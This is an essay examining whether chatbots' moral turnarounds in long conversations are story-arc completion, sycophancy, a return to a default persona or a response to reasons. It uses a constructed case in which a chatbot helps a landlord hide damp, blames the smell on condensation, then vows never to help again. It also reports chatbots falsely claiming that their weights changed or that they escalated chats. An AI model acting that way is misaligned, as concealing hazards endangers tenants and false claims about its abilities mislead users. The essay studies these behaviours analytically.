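# Are moral turnarounds in long chatbot conversations just story arcs being completed?

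## What a moral turnaround in a chat is, and what could explain it

A moral turnaround is a point in a conversation where a chatbot disowns its earlier moral stance or conduct and states a better one. It may admit a wrong, describe a lesson and promise to act differently. This can mean that the model behind the chatbot will behave better from then on. It can also mean that the conversation had come to resemble a story about wrongdoing, and such stories tend to continue with remorse. For an evaluator who has only the transcript, the wording of the apology is poor evidence of which explanation is right, because it could be the same in both cases.

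In a constructed example, a landlord and a general-purpose chatbot exchange 40 messages in a single chat over two months, about a ground-floor flat she wants to let. In message 5 she mentions damp in the back bedroom and asks for a listing that won't put viewers off. The chatbot writes "freshly painted" and "period character", and suggests photographing the room from the doorway to keep the outside wall out of the frame. Later the new tenant asks about the smell, and the chatbot drafts a reply blaming it on condensation. In message 39 the landlord reports that the tenant's four-year-old is in hospital with breathing trouble, that the doctor asked about mould, and that she feels sick about it. In message 40 the chatbot apologises for helping to hide a danger from a family, and says that it has learned from this and will never again help anyone conceal a hazard in a home.

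"Apologises" and "vows" describe the kind of text the chatbot produced, but not what caused it. In the chatbot's text, "learned" implies that something in the system has changed, while "never again" and "anyone" imply that the change will outlast this chat and affect people who had no part in it. Whether that could be true depends on how these systems work.

### What a chat can and cannot change

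A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting how text continues, across an enormous collection of books, web pages and code. This produces a base model, which will continue any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Post-training then turns this "predictive text model into an AI assistant", as Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, puts it in a passage quoted in the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*.

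*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the same history in terms of characters. Pre-training teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. The model's persona is the character whose words it is producing at a given moment. In message 2 of the landlord's chat, the persona is presumably the default Assistant, but by message 30 that is less obvious.

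When the landlord sends a message, the model receives the context: all the text it can see, including the conversation so far. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, compares this to calling a stateless function. Text goes in, a continuation comes out, and the function keeps no trace of the call. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $c$ for the context and $r$ for a reply, the model supplies a probability for each possible reply,

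$$p_\theta(r \mid c),$$

and the software draws one. Message 40 is a draw with the first 39 messages as $c$. Message 42 would be a draw with 41 messages as $c$, the vow among them. The weights $\theta$ are the same both times, and they are the same for every other customer using that version of the model. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, on this point: the model file "never changes and is immutable once loaded", and tens of thousands of servers run identical copies.

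So the vow can affect later replies in the same chat, but only as text in the model's input. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025), a paper on chatbots in medicine, gives a similar example. If a user asks a chatbot to put more weight on lifestyle when it discusses high cholesterol, it will do so for the rest of that chat, but the next user will get the old approach. Likewise, if another landlord opens a chat tomorrow and asks for a listing that hides damp, the model's input will include none of these 40 messages. Even in the original chat, the input could lose the vow if the conversation grew longer than the model can process at once.

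Since $\theta$ did not change, the probability that the model would write this apology after this conversation was already fixed before the landlord typed a word. Message 40 shows how the function behaves on an input that nobody had tried before.

Saved memory complicates this a little because, as Willison explains, the chatbot can record a short note during a conversation, which the software then adds to the context of later ones. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember from information that ChatGPT draws from past chats. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has also curated memories from the chat history. With notes $m$, the reply comes from $p_\theta(r \mid m, c)$. If a line such as "do not help this user hide hazards" were saved in $m$, the landlord's next chat would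 start with that line in its context, but other landlords' chats would be unaffected. Even in her own chats, the chatbot might not follow the note. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that the 2026 system scored 71.3% on OpenAI's internal measure of adherence to users' preferences, up from 55.3% the year before.

For the evaluator, memory is mainly a source of contamination. A follow-up question from the landlord's account may get a better answer because of a stored note. Deleting the original chat first may not prevent this, since OpenAI warns that doing so does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

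The conversation could change $\theta$ only if the developer later trained on it. Many providers' terms let them use conversations to improve their models, and Willison complains that providers are notoriously secretive about what they do with those conversations. If the developer did include the landlord's chat, it would make that choice some time afterwards, and the chatbot could not have known of it when it wrote message 40. The vow would not determine the effect of the training either. Depending on how the developer used the transcript, training could reinforce the many replies that helped with the concealment as easily as the single one that regretted it.

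### Chatbots that reported a permanent change

Chatbots nevertheless tell people that conversations have changed them. The University of Sydney (2025) warns prospective users that AI systems often confidently say they are systems that learn.

One user of Google's Gemini posted a long example, *Deep Conversations with LLMs*, on Google's forum for AI developers. After much philosophical discussion, the user suggested that Gemini's existence had shifted beyond the chatroom towards its "core", and asked it to confirm this. Gemini called the insight "frighteningly accurate". It wrote that the conversation had fixed a way of thinking into the weight structure of its neural network, and that its core had "permanently changed". When the user asked whether this would carry over to new users, Gemini's answer was inconsistent. It wrote that its "Global Weights" had not completely changed and that it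 had acquired a capability, but a few paragraphs later it wrote that everyone it met would experience the attitude this user had taught it. The claim about the weights was false, because chatting does not alter them. New users could not experience the attitude either, because their chats would contain nothing from this one. It also matters that the user supplied the idea and asked Gemini to agree.

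A commenter on an online forum described a blunter case. A chatbot had said that the material on tariffs in a conversation had convinced it, and that it had therefore decided to change the answers it gave to everyone from then on. When given arguments that this was impossible, it told a similar story and insisted that this had been its position all along. The commenter sent screenshots of the contradictions, and when these were put into the same chat, the chatbot responded in the same way. The account is second-hand and has no transcript, so its details are uncertain. Even so, a chatbot in one conversation can't control what the model answers in others, so it could not have changed the answers everyone got. The tariff material may well have shifted the model's answers for the rest of that chat.

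The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, is closer to the landlord's, because the false statement came with an admission of harm. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how ChatGPT encouraged Brooks, over some 300 hours, to believe that he had found a world-changing mathematical formula. When Brooks realised what had been going on, ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now" for OpenAI to review, and wrote that it had already submitted several critical flags. ChatGPT had no such ability, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole chat, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had gained one. According to Adler's analysis, quoted in Futurism, Brooks wanted OpenAI to fix the behaviour for other users and got "a bunch of false promises". The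 false statements were about reporting in Brooks's case and about learning in the landlord's, but in both the chatbot offered a remedy for people outside the chat that it could not deliver.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All 19 had received messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience or its abilities, and the category for abilities includes commitments it could not plausibly keep. Because everyone in the sample had reported harm, the figure doesn't show how common such messages are in ordinary use.

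Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, ran a more controlled test. They define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the chatbot's tools or runtime can carry out. They sent models 293 requests that invite such promises, such as asking the chatbot to remember a shellfish allergy for next time. Four small open-weight models, with no memory tool and no information about their own set-up, failed on 82% of the requests to remember something, either promising to do it or claiming they already had. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed on only 4.4% of all requests under the same conditions and usually told the user it could not do what they asked. The same model also graded the responses, which makes the 4.4% less reliable. These results suggest that better models have largely stopped making such promises in response to a single plain request, but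 the benchmark does not cover vows made after 40 increasingly emotional messages.

This definition is useful partly because whether a promise is empty depends on the system's configuration when the promise is made, not on what happens later. The landlord's chatbot has no means of binding its conduct towards "anyone", so its vow is empty in that sense. The vow could still come true, because the model might refuse the next landlord anyway.

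### Three scopes of change

That possibility concerns the model's dispositions, meaning stable patterns in how it would act across a range of situations, including ones that did not occur. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a model can likewise be disposed to refuse to hide hazards even if nobody ever asks it to hide one. For a model with fixed weights, the pattern lies in $p_\theta(r \mid c)$ over many different contexts, whereas message 40 is one sample from one context. Those contexts include a landlord with damp, a car dealer with faulty brakes, and a caterer with a bad batch of chicken, with and without a sick child involved.

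"The model changed" can therefore mean three things, and they differ in how far the change reaches.

The narrowest is a change in this reply. In message 40 the chatbot disowns what it did earlier, and the transcript is enough to show that. Because the software draws replies at random from a distribution, a rerun from message 39 might have produced a shorter apology, or advice about dehumidifiers instead.

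A larger change would last for the rest of the conversation. Suppose that in message 41 the landlord asks for a listing in the same style as before for her other flat, which is also damp. If the chatbot declines, and keeps declining when she asks less directly, then the turnaround has changed how it behaves in this chat. This can happen even though the model's weights stay fixed, because the context now includes the turnaround.

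The vow describes a change across all conversations, which an ordinary chat cannot bring about. The evaluator can still test whether the model already has the disposition that the vow describes. This requires fresh chats where the vow does not appear, including tasks that look nothing like the original scene (a transfer test). The transcript already provides some evidence against this disposition, since the model, with exactly the same weights, spent most of the chat helping to hide the damp.

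### Four explanations of message 40

Why did the apology appear at all? The evaluator has four explanations to separate.

The story-completion explanation is that the turnaround came because it was the likely next event in the kind of story the transcript resembles. By message 39 the chat contains a concealment, an innocent victim and a discovery. These make up most of a redemption plot, in which a character does wrong, faces it and changes for the better. The simulator view holds that a language model predicts text by simulating the characters and situations that could have produced it. On this view, a contrite reply is just a good prediction of what comes next. If story completion is the main cause, the apology should depend more on the dramatic shape of the chat than on the facts about damp.

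But the landlord also wrote that she felt sick about it, and the chatbot may have been agreeing with her. Sycophancy means agreeing with a view because the user holds it, regardless of the reasons given. A sycophantic chatbot can echo negative feelings as well as positive ones. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's account of an update that made one of its models too eager to please, including by "validating doubts" and "reinforcing negative emotions". A chatbot with that tendency would reinforce the landlord's guilt. If she had written instead that children are always catching something and the tenant was making a fuss, it might have helped her draft a stiff letter.

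A third possible explanation, return to default, is that the odd part of the transcript is messages 6 to 38. Post-training may have given the model a default persona that does not help to hide health hazards. The chat may then have drawn it away from that persona in small steps, each reasonable enough given the one before, until the news about the child brought the default back. If so, the chatbot learned nothing, but a fresh chat might still go well, because the default assistant might have refused even at the start if plainly asked to hide damp.

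The remaining explanation, which the apology suggests, is a response to reasons, meaning a change that follows the quality of the arguments and facts in the conversation. A child in hospital and a doctor asking about mould are evidence that the damp is dangerous, so a reply that takes account of them should differ from one written earlier. The reply should also differ if the facts were different. If the doctor had traced the illness to a virus from nursery, a chatbot responding to reasons would withdraw its claim to have harmed the child but still object to the misleading listing. That objection is a little awkward for the chatbot in the example, since it knew about the damp from message 5 and could have objected then.

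None of the four explanations determines how long the change lasts or how widely it holds across conversations. A change made in response to reasons may last for only one reply, and a return to default may reflect a disposition the model has in most conversations.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The facts about the child might bring back the default persona, which then apologises in the phrases of a redemption plot because the chat has the shape of one. Some of the explanations also overlap. Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as "something roughly like a character in an LLM-generated story". If they are right, a return to the default persona is also characterisation, and the evaluator has to ask whether the plot or the character contributed more to the turnaround. Removing one possible cause at a time can also mislead the evaluator. If the landlord's guilt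 and the child's illness would each have been enough to produce an apology, the apology will remain when either one is removed, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

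## Why a language model might finish a story

Story completion can explain message 40 only if the shape of the earlier text makes an apology more probable, whether or not that text contains a reason to apologise. Several writers on language models have described a mechanism that would do this. Most of them worried that a friendly chatbot might turn nasty, so their arguments need some adjusting to fit one that turns good.

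### The assistant as a character

The simulator view takes its name from *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus. It was written in September 2022, just before ChatGPT, as Scott Alexander notes in his summary, *Janus' Simulators* (2023). Earlier writers had sorted future AI into agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's series of text predictors, fitted none of these categories. It had been trained only to predict text, so it could write a schemer's or a saint's lines without sharing their aims. janus compared the model to a law of physics, and the characters in its output to objects that move under that law.

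janus also applies the comparison to plots, for example one in which an ambitious villain's hubris leads to a fatal oversight. The model writes both the villain's plan and the oversight that ruins it, because such stories tend to go that way.

janus was describing base models, which have no default assistant. Alexander added one. In a passage that the RLHF Book quotes, he wrote that if developers punish a simulator for producing bad characters, it ends up with a single good one: "Now it only ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant" (helpful, honest and harmless). Taken literally, this makes the landlord's chat hard to explain, since an honest character would not have blamed the smell on condensation.

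Marks and colleagues list *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) among the forerunners of their account. The paper describes a chatbot's replies as role play and says the model need not have settled on one role. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have chosen one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that still fits all its earlier replies. Likewise, at message 30 there may be no fact about whether the landlord is talking to a loyal accomplice or to a decent assistant about to have a crisis of conscience, because either could have written everything so far.

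In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argued that the assistant, considered as a piece of character writing, is badly underspecified. In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist suggested that developers chose some of the assistant's traits early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, and that models filled in the rest. As a result, whether a chatbot refuses a request can depend on how the model happens to interpret the character on that run. In the landlord's chat, probably nobody specified what the assistant does after two months of helping to hide damp from a family, so the model has to fill that in, and its training text contains many other wrongdoers it could draw on. The character may not be getting any better defined. In April 2026, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reported the impression that assistant characters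 were becoming less coherent even as the models became more capable.

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, the Assistant is a more substantial character, with traits they think are stable enough to support ordinary psychological reasoning. For instance, from Claude's preference against answering harmful queries, one can predict that it would also object to being retrained to answer them. But they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant's traits explain, and they consider one possibility very close to story completion, that the model is simulating a whole story in which the Assistant is a character. They compare this to *Breaking Bad*, with an Assistant that is helpful at first and later becomes corrupt. The corruption would come from the narrative or its implied author, not from the Assistant's plans. In the same way, the Assistant could repent in message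 40 because the story had reached the point of redemption, even if nothing in the Assistant's character made repentance likely.

Colin Fraser, quoted in Willison (2025), also sees a chat as a fictional transcript in which the user writes one character's lines and the model writes the other's. But he disagrees with janus about what drives the text. He thinks the model picks its words at random, with odds that training has weighted towards whatever would please the people who rate its output. If so, the chatbot might apologise because raters liked apologies, and a story arc wouldn't be needed to explain it.

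These accounts differ in how much the story can influence the model's behavior. If post-training has produced one well-defined character, the plot can only affect which of the things that character would do anyway the model does, but if the character is loosely defined, the model could do almost anything the plot suggested.

### Inferring the kind of text

The mechanism fits in one line. Let $g$ stand for a kind of text, such as an advice session or a confession drama. With $c$ for the context and $r$ for a reply, as before,

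$$p(r \mid c) = \sum_g p(r \mid g, c)\; p(g \mid c).$$

The probability of a reply is an average of its probabilities in each kind of text, weighted by how likely the transcript is to be of that kind. Those weights change as the conversation goes on. By Bayes' rule, each new message multiplies the odds between two kinds of text by the ratio of the message's probabilities in them.

This example uses invented numbers, leaves out the hospital for now, and assumes that the text can only be an advice session or a confession drama. At the start, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of an advice session, so the drama has a probability of 5%. Three of the landlord's turns then add details that would suit a drama: the new tenant cried when she got the keys, she has sent a thank-you card with her child's drawing of the house on it, and it is three in the morning and the landlord can't sleep. Each of these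 turns is four times as likely in the drama as in an advice session. The next reply has a 60% chance of being repentant in the drama and a 5% chance in an advice session.

| Dramatic turns so far | Odds, drama to advice | Probability of drama | Chance that the next reply is repentant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% | 8% |
| 1 | 4 to 19 | 17% | 15% |
| 2 | 16 to 19 | 46% | 30% |
| 3 | 64 to 19 | 77% | 47% |

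In the last column, the first figure is $0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.08$ and the final figure is $0.77 \times 0.60 + 0.23 \times 0.05 \approx 0.47$. Repentance is now about six times as likely, although nobody has offered an argument against hiding damp or any new fact about it. If the landlord next asks how to register the deposit, and that question is four times more likely in an advice session, the chance of repentance drops back to 30%.

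The sum treats each turn as fresh evidence, which overstates the total. Once a landlord has described the tears and the card, a sleepless night is less surprising in either kind of text, so its ratio should be nearer to one. In a real transcript, a message that makes the drama more probable will often also be a good reason to change course. For example, news that a child is in hospital is also a good reason to stop hiding damp.

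A deeper problem is that the formula holds for any way of dividing text into kinds, as long as the probabilities are coherent, even if nothing in the model's weights corresponds to a kind such as "confession drama". Cleo Nardo, a writer on AI alignment, used a similar sum over simulated processes in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023). Nardo admitted in the comments that the division is not unique, which leaves the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial" until someone finds a principled way to choose. The formula is therefore useful to an evaluator only if the kinds of text are fixed in advance, because anyone who invents a genre after reading message 40 can make the apology look inevitable.

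There is some evidence that finished chatbots, and not only base models, do something like this. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the sentence as a field in a programming notebook and filled in the rest of the file instead of writing a poem. In a case closer to storytelling, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and the model filled in making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, which is a stock one in writing about AI takeover. However, the text they supplied was already most of a villain's confession. In the landlord's chat, nobody wrote any of the chatbot's words for it, although its own earlier replies are part of the context and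 may have a similar effect.

### The Waluigi effect

The best-known argument about plot in chatbot conversations points the other way. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the opposite property. In it, Nardo calls a well-behaved character Luigi and its opposite Waluigi, after the amiable Nintendo character and his spiteful double.

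Nardo gave three explanations, which the post presents as versions of a single one. In ordinary text, rules tend to appear where people break them, so a reader who sees a forum notice banning talk of pink elephants has more reason to expect users to discuss them later. Specifying a character's traits also takes a lot of information, but reversing them takes very little. And stories that introduce a hero usually later introduce an antagonist with the opposite traits. In Nardo's example, the prompt describes a chatbot called Bob who hates croissants. A reader who came across that dialogue in a novel might well suspect that Bob secretly loves them and will end up leading a breakfast rebellion.

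The post also conjectured that long conversations end up with the model playing the bad character. It argued that a single bad line is enough to rule out a good character, who would never say it, but no good line can rule out a bad character, who may be pretending. The model can therefore switch from good to bad at any moment but not switch back. Nardo cited early transcripts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, in which it became hostile and never went back to being polite.

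Commenters found a mistake in the part about inevitability. Suppose the good character always writes A, while the bad one writes A or B with equal chance. Every A then doubles the odds that the character is good. If the two start out equally likely, the chance of ever seeing a B is one half, however long the conversation runs. Others defended the conjecture by pointing out that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If it processes only the last ten lines, the probability that the character is bad can't fall below 1 in 1,025, so a B will eventually appear. If the bad character never goes back to A after that, the model will keep playing the bad character. With a hundred lines, however, that minimum is less than one in $10^{30}$, so the limit makes little difference for models that can process long conversations. Nardo eventually conceded that "the waluigi transitions aren't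 inevitable".

The observations were mixed too. One commenter had seen Bing drift back to being a fairly normal assistant, and had got one harmful answer from ChatGPT, which then behaved well on the next request. In the Bing conversation about *Avatar* showings that Nardo singled out, the user had not tried to steer the chatbot back.

This theory has trouble explaining turnarounds towards the good. By the time the landlord's chatbot blames condensation, it has written something an honest assistant would not write, so the probability that it is an honest assistant should stay near zero for the rest of the chat. Message 40 could then come from a good character who had only been posing as an accomplice, though Nardo guessed that such characters were rare. Otherwise it comes from a bad character who is temporarily being nice, and the landlord should be able to get her misleading listing by asking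 again in message 41.

Commenters replied that fiction is full of villains who reform, and of apparent villains who turn out to have been brainwashed. One wrote that human storytelling has "a strong prevailing wind in favor of happy endings". Another thought that stories that go from good to bad and back to good were rarer than stories that only go from bad to good. If so, a model would be more likely to reform the character once the innocent start of the conversation was no longer in its context.

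The difficulty comes from summing over characters whose natures are fixed. If $g$ ranges over plots instead, a bad line no longer rules out a good ending. The message about condensation counts against a plot in which an honest assistant helps a landlord let a flat, but it fits a redemption plot well, since redemption requires a wrong. It fits a crime story equally well. So the mechanism favours common endings, good or bad. Whether models tend to supply moral ones has to be measured.

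### Three objections

Some critics doubted that any of this persists after post-training. One commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* expected the problem to fade as models trained on more conversations in which a helpful assistant makes and corrects small mistakes. Models would learn from these that such conversations are a separate kind of text, in which the usual rules of plot do not apply.

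In the comments on *the void*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, responded to the worry that writing about dangerous AI helps bring it about. He suggested that such writing might shift the balance between a good and a bad persona by a couple of bits, where each bit doubles the odds, but that post-training applies so much more pressure that it swamps the difference.

The same reasoning applies to the landlord's chat. Three turns with a ratio of four each add up to six bits. If post-training had set the odds against a confession drama at about a million to one, or 20 bits, those three turns would raise its probability to only about 0.006%, and it would take ten of them to reach even odds. Story completion would then need a long, dramatic conversation. That could happen in a chat of 40 messages, half of them the landlord's, but not in most short ones.

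Another participant in that discussion replied to Hubinger that many characters would behave equally well during training, so training alone can't determine which one the model ends up with. The characters may differ only in situations that training never covered, and two months of gradual complicity could easily be such a situation.

Post-training does change the model's predictions, and not only in the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that told Claude Sonnet 4.5 a coin toss would decide its task, with heads for a probability problem about dice and tails for a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas across many variants of the test the base model usually gave the two results about equal odds. Predicting human writing would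 not by itself explain this skew towards heads. One explanation Marks and colleagues consider is that post-training taught the model to predict situations in which things go the way the Assistant would like. If so, the model might favour a repentant ending because the Assistant prefers it, and story completion would be hard to separate from a return to default.

Post-training may also have taught models to apologise in assistant conversations, independently of any story arc. In another of their examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It answered no, reversed itself at once, and apologised for the confusion. This exchange isn't a redemption plot, so the 5% chance of repentance that the worked example gave to an advice session may be too low, at least for brief apologies.

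Another objection is that the model may be tracking an author rather than a character. As Marks and colleagues point out, continuing a story means modelling its implied author as well as its characters. Authors can reform a villain in a sentence or reveal that the whole crime was a dream, and many write inconsistent characters without meaning to. One wicked line is therefore weak evidence about the next, because what comes next depends on the sort of writer behind it. On this view, the landlord's style could matter as much as the events she reports. A change of heart would be more likely if her messages read like the closing chapters of a sentimental novel than if she described the same events in clipped notes headed with a postcode.

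Turnarounds may also happen simply because opposites are easy to specify, with no story involved. This is Nardo's point about reversing traits, taken on its own. Reversing one trait turns a chatbot that hides hazards into one that vows never to hide them. But if this were the whole explanation, opinions with no moral weight should flip just as readily. A chatbot that has praised croissants for 38 messages should be about as likely to renounce them as the landlord's chatbot is to renounce hiding damp. Ease of reversal doesn't explain the timing either, since the opposite was just as easy to specify in message 12.

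### What story completion predicts

All four explanations can account for the same apology, so they differ mainly in what they predict if the conversation had gone differently. Story completion predicts that the thank-you card and the tears over the keys will make a turnaround more likely, even though they give no reason for one. A chatbot that responded only to reasons would ignore them. The landlord's sleepless night is a less useful test because it reveals her feelings, which a sycophantic chatbot might echo. The clearest test is a conversation in which all the drama comes from the tenant and the landlord stays brisk and unbothered, because sycophancy would then favour carrying on as before while story completion would still favour remorse.

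The timing of the news should matter too. Remorse usually comes late in a redemption plot, so word from the hospital should produce more of it in message 39 than in message 7. The comparison is fair only if the chatbot has done the same amount of wrong by each point, because otherwise it has more to apologise for at the later one. Forty messages about paint colours and deposit schemes could add length without adding guilt, but they would also make the chat look less like a drama.

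If the model is predicting a plot, characters other than the Assistant should also be likely to repent in the same position, such as a letting agent in a short story or an adviser in a transcript continued by a base model. A base model has no post-trained default to return to, so the return-to-default explanation doesn't predict a turnaround there. This comparison can't rule out that the model is responding to reasons, since a base model can also simulate someone who listens to them.

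The most distinctive prediction of story completion is that the same facts can make the chatbot behave worse. Suppose the earlier messages read like a crime story in which the partners protect each other whenever someone asks questions. The damp, the child and the doctor are as before, and the landlord gives no hint of what she wants to do. Neither the facts nor her attitude favours a cover-up, and the default assistant would presumably not suggest one. But if the chatbot is completing the story, it should become more likely to offer her a letter denying that she ever knew about the damp.

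## Checking whether a transcript follows a redemption plot

If moral turnarounds are story completion, the landlord's chatbot should repent more when the chat resembles a redemption plot. To test this, an evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether a transcript resembles one, and must set that rule before anyone reads message 40. Narrative scholars can supply most of the vocabulary, and psychologists have spent decades coding redemption in people's life stories. Computer measurements of mood in novels are less useful here because they mostly measure something other than redemption.

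### Breach, masterplots and closure

Narratologists, who study how narratives are built, distinguish the fabula, which is the events in chronological order, from the discourse, which is how a text presents them (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*). In the landlord's chat, the child presumably became ill some time before message 39, but the reader learns of it all at once in that message, near the end. If the tenant had mentioned a cough every week from message 20 onwards, the fabula would be nearly the same, but the climax would be much weaker.

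The psychologist Jerome Bruner argued that events are worth telling as a story only when something breaks their expected course. Teaching notes from Le Moyne College summarise his point as the rule that good stories always involve a character's encounter with trouble. A chat about deposit schemes has no such trouble, but the landlord's chat has two candidates. The first is the misleading listing that the chatbot wrote in message 6, which is a wrong, though nobody in the chat treats it as out of the ordinary. The second is the news from the hospital in message 39, which is out of the ordinary but isn't something the chatbot did. A coder who looks only for Bruner's kind of breach will find the hospital news and may miss the wrong that the chatbot later apologises for.

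A masterplot is a recognisable story template that recurs across a culture, such as Cinderella. The narratologist H. Porter Abbott, whose textbook popularised the term, also distinguished two kinds of closure. A story can satisfy the expectations it raises, and it can answer the questions it raises. Message 40 does the first much better than the second. A reader who recognises a redemption plot by message 39 expects remorse and gets it, but still doesn't know whether the chatbot will write the next misleading listing.

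Someone who recognises the plot still can't tell exactly when each event will come. In *The efficient plots hypothesis*, Schmidt (2016) suggested, half in jest, that authors keep the mood of the next few pages as unpredictable as share prices, because readers who could foresee it would get bored. Schmidt wrote that a romantic comedy always has a temporary break-up, but that it may come 40% or 70% of the way through. Timing is even harder to predict in a chat, which has no fixed length, and the model can't predict that message 40 will be the last. It therefore takes more evidence to show that an apology was due at exactly that point than to show that one was due eventually.

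### Redemption and a better mood

The psychologist Dan McAdams developed the usual method for finding redemption in life stories. The philosopher Ying Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, quotes his 1999 coding manual, which counts a sequence as redemptive if something bad "leads to a demonstrably 'good' or emotionally positive outcome". The narrator only has to believe that the bad event caused the good outcome. Message 40 would probably qualify, because the chatbot describes a harm and reports that it learned from it, and a coder would not have to check whether it did.

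McAdams's category is also much wider than moral redemption. Sagi and Jones (2018), in *Cognition and Emotion in Narratives of Redemption*, list the six forms he found common in American life stories: atonement, emancipation, upward mobility, recovery, enlightenment and development. Only atonement requires a wrong. In one story they treat as redemptive, nobody does anything that calls for an apology. A teacher whose mother died ran up debts, drank in front of the television, and ended up more cynical "but also more appreciative". An evaluator of moral turnarounds therefore needs a narrower category, in which the character who improves is the one who did the wrong.

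Even that is too loose if any later improvement counts. Liu argues that cause and effect alone can't distinguish redemption from mere improvement. In one example, a songwriter moves to Los Angeles, fails for years, and meets a good partner at the coffee shop where she works to pay the rent. Her failed career led to the relationship, but the relationship doesn't redeem it, because music plays no part in the relationship. In another, a man's marriage ends because he never talks through a quarrel. He works out what he did wrong and becomes more conciliatory, which later wins him a promotion. The promotion redeems the bad period because it came from a lesson he learned from the failed marriage.

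Liu sets two conditions for such a connection. The lesson must refer to what caused the bad event or made it bad, and it must show in something good that happens later. Liu is writing about how well a person's life goes for that person, so the good event can be a promotion. For a moral turnaround, it would have to be better conduct towards others, but both conditions still apply. Message 40 meets the first, since "never again help anyone conceal a hazard in a home" refers directly to the wrong, but nothing in the transcript meets the second.

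This gives a working distinction between a redemption plot and an improvement in mood. Suppose message 39 had reported that the child was home and well and that the landlord was relieved. The chat would end happily but without redemption, because the chatbot would not have faced anything. A redemption plot can also end unhappily, as when a character confesses and goes to prison.

Researchers who study life stories have a related worry that people whose stories contain a lot of growth may just tell everything in a positive way. Similarly, a chatbot's apparent turnaround could just reflect a habit of ending most replies on a hopeful note. Before reading much into the last line of message 40, an evaluator should check whether messages 12 and 26 end the same way.

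Sagi and Jones tested how much of this a computer can detect. They took 97 accounts of a low point in life, written by current and former teachers, of which human coders had judged 46 redemptive and 51 not. The program scored each sentence by how closely its words were associated with lists of positive and negative emotional words, and with lists of words for virtue and vice. The combined score rose more over the course of the redemptive stories. When Sagi and Jones analysed the two kinds of list separately, only the moral words distinguished the redemptive stories. They concluded that reasoning matters more than feeling in such stories. That conclusion is a bit strong, because one result reaching significance while another falls short doesn't establish a difference between them, and the list of negative emotional words did separate the two groups when tested alone.

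The story-by-story figures are more useful for judging a single transcript. The score rose in 33 of the 46 redemptive stories (72%) and in 23 of the 47 others that could be scored (49%). A rising score is thus about one and a half times as likely in a redemptive story, so in the earlier sum over kinds of text it would move even odds only to about three to two.

### Six emotional arcs

The best-known study of story shapes, *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes* (Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues, 2016), measured only emotion. It used books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. An early version covered 1,737 books. Stricter filters reduced this to 1,327 in the published version, mostly English fiction of between 20,000 and 100,000 words.

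They scored each book by sliding a window of 10,000 words through it. People had rated the happiness of individual words beforehand, and the score of a window $T$ is the average rating of its words,

$$h(T) = \sum_w h(w)\, p_T(w),$$

where $h(w)$ is the rating of word $w$ and $p_T(w)$ is its share of the rated words in the window. Plotting the scores in order gives the book's emotional arc.

Reagan and colleagues then looked for common shapes in three ways. Singular value decomposition finds a small set of basic curves that can be added in different amounts to approximate each book's arc. Hierarchical clustering starts with single books and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. A self-organising map, a simple neural network, places similar arcs near each other on a grid. They reported that all three methods produced the same six arcs, although their detailed results are less uniform.

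| Arc | Movement | Share of books in the hierarchical clustering | Found by the self-organising map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rags to riches | rise | 5% | yes |
| Tragedy | fall | 32% | yes |
| Man in a hole | fall, rise | 30% | yes |
| Icarus | rise, fall | no cluster reported | yes |
| Cinderella | rise, fall, rise | no cluster reported | no |
| Oedipus | fall, rise, fall | 31% | yes |

The number six comes from the first method. Each mode can be added or subtracted, which gives a shape and its upside-down version, so three modes give six arcs. Icarus, for example, is man in a hole upside down. Using two modes would have given Reagan and colleagues four arcs, and using four would have given them eight.

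The arc that most resembles redemption is "man in a hole", the novelist Kurt Vonnegut's name for a fall followed by a rise. Nearly a third of the books in the study have this arc. But Reagan and colleagues warn that an emotional arc gives no direct information about plot, so the figure doesn't show how many of the books follow the same path as the landlord's chatbot. For example, a story in which a landlord's flat floods and her insurer pays for the damage can have this arc without the landlord reforming.

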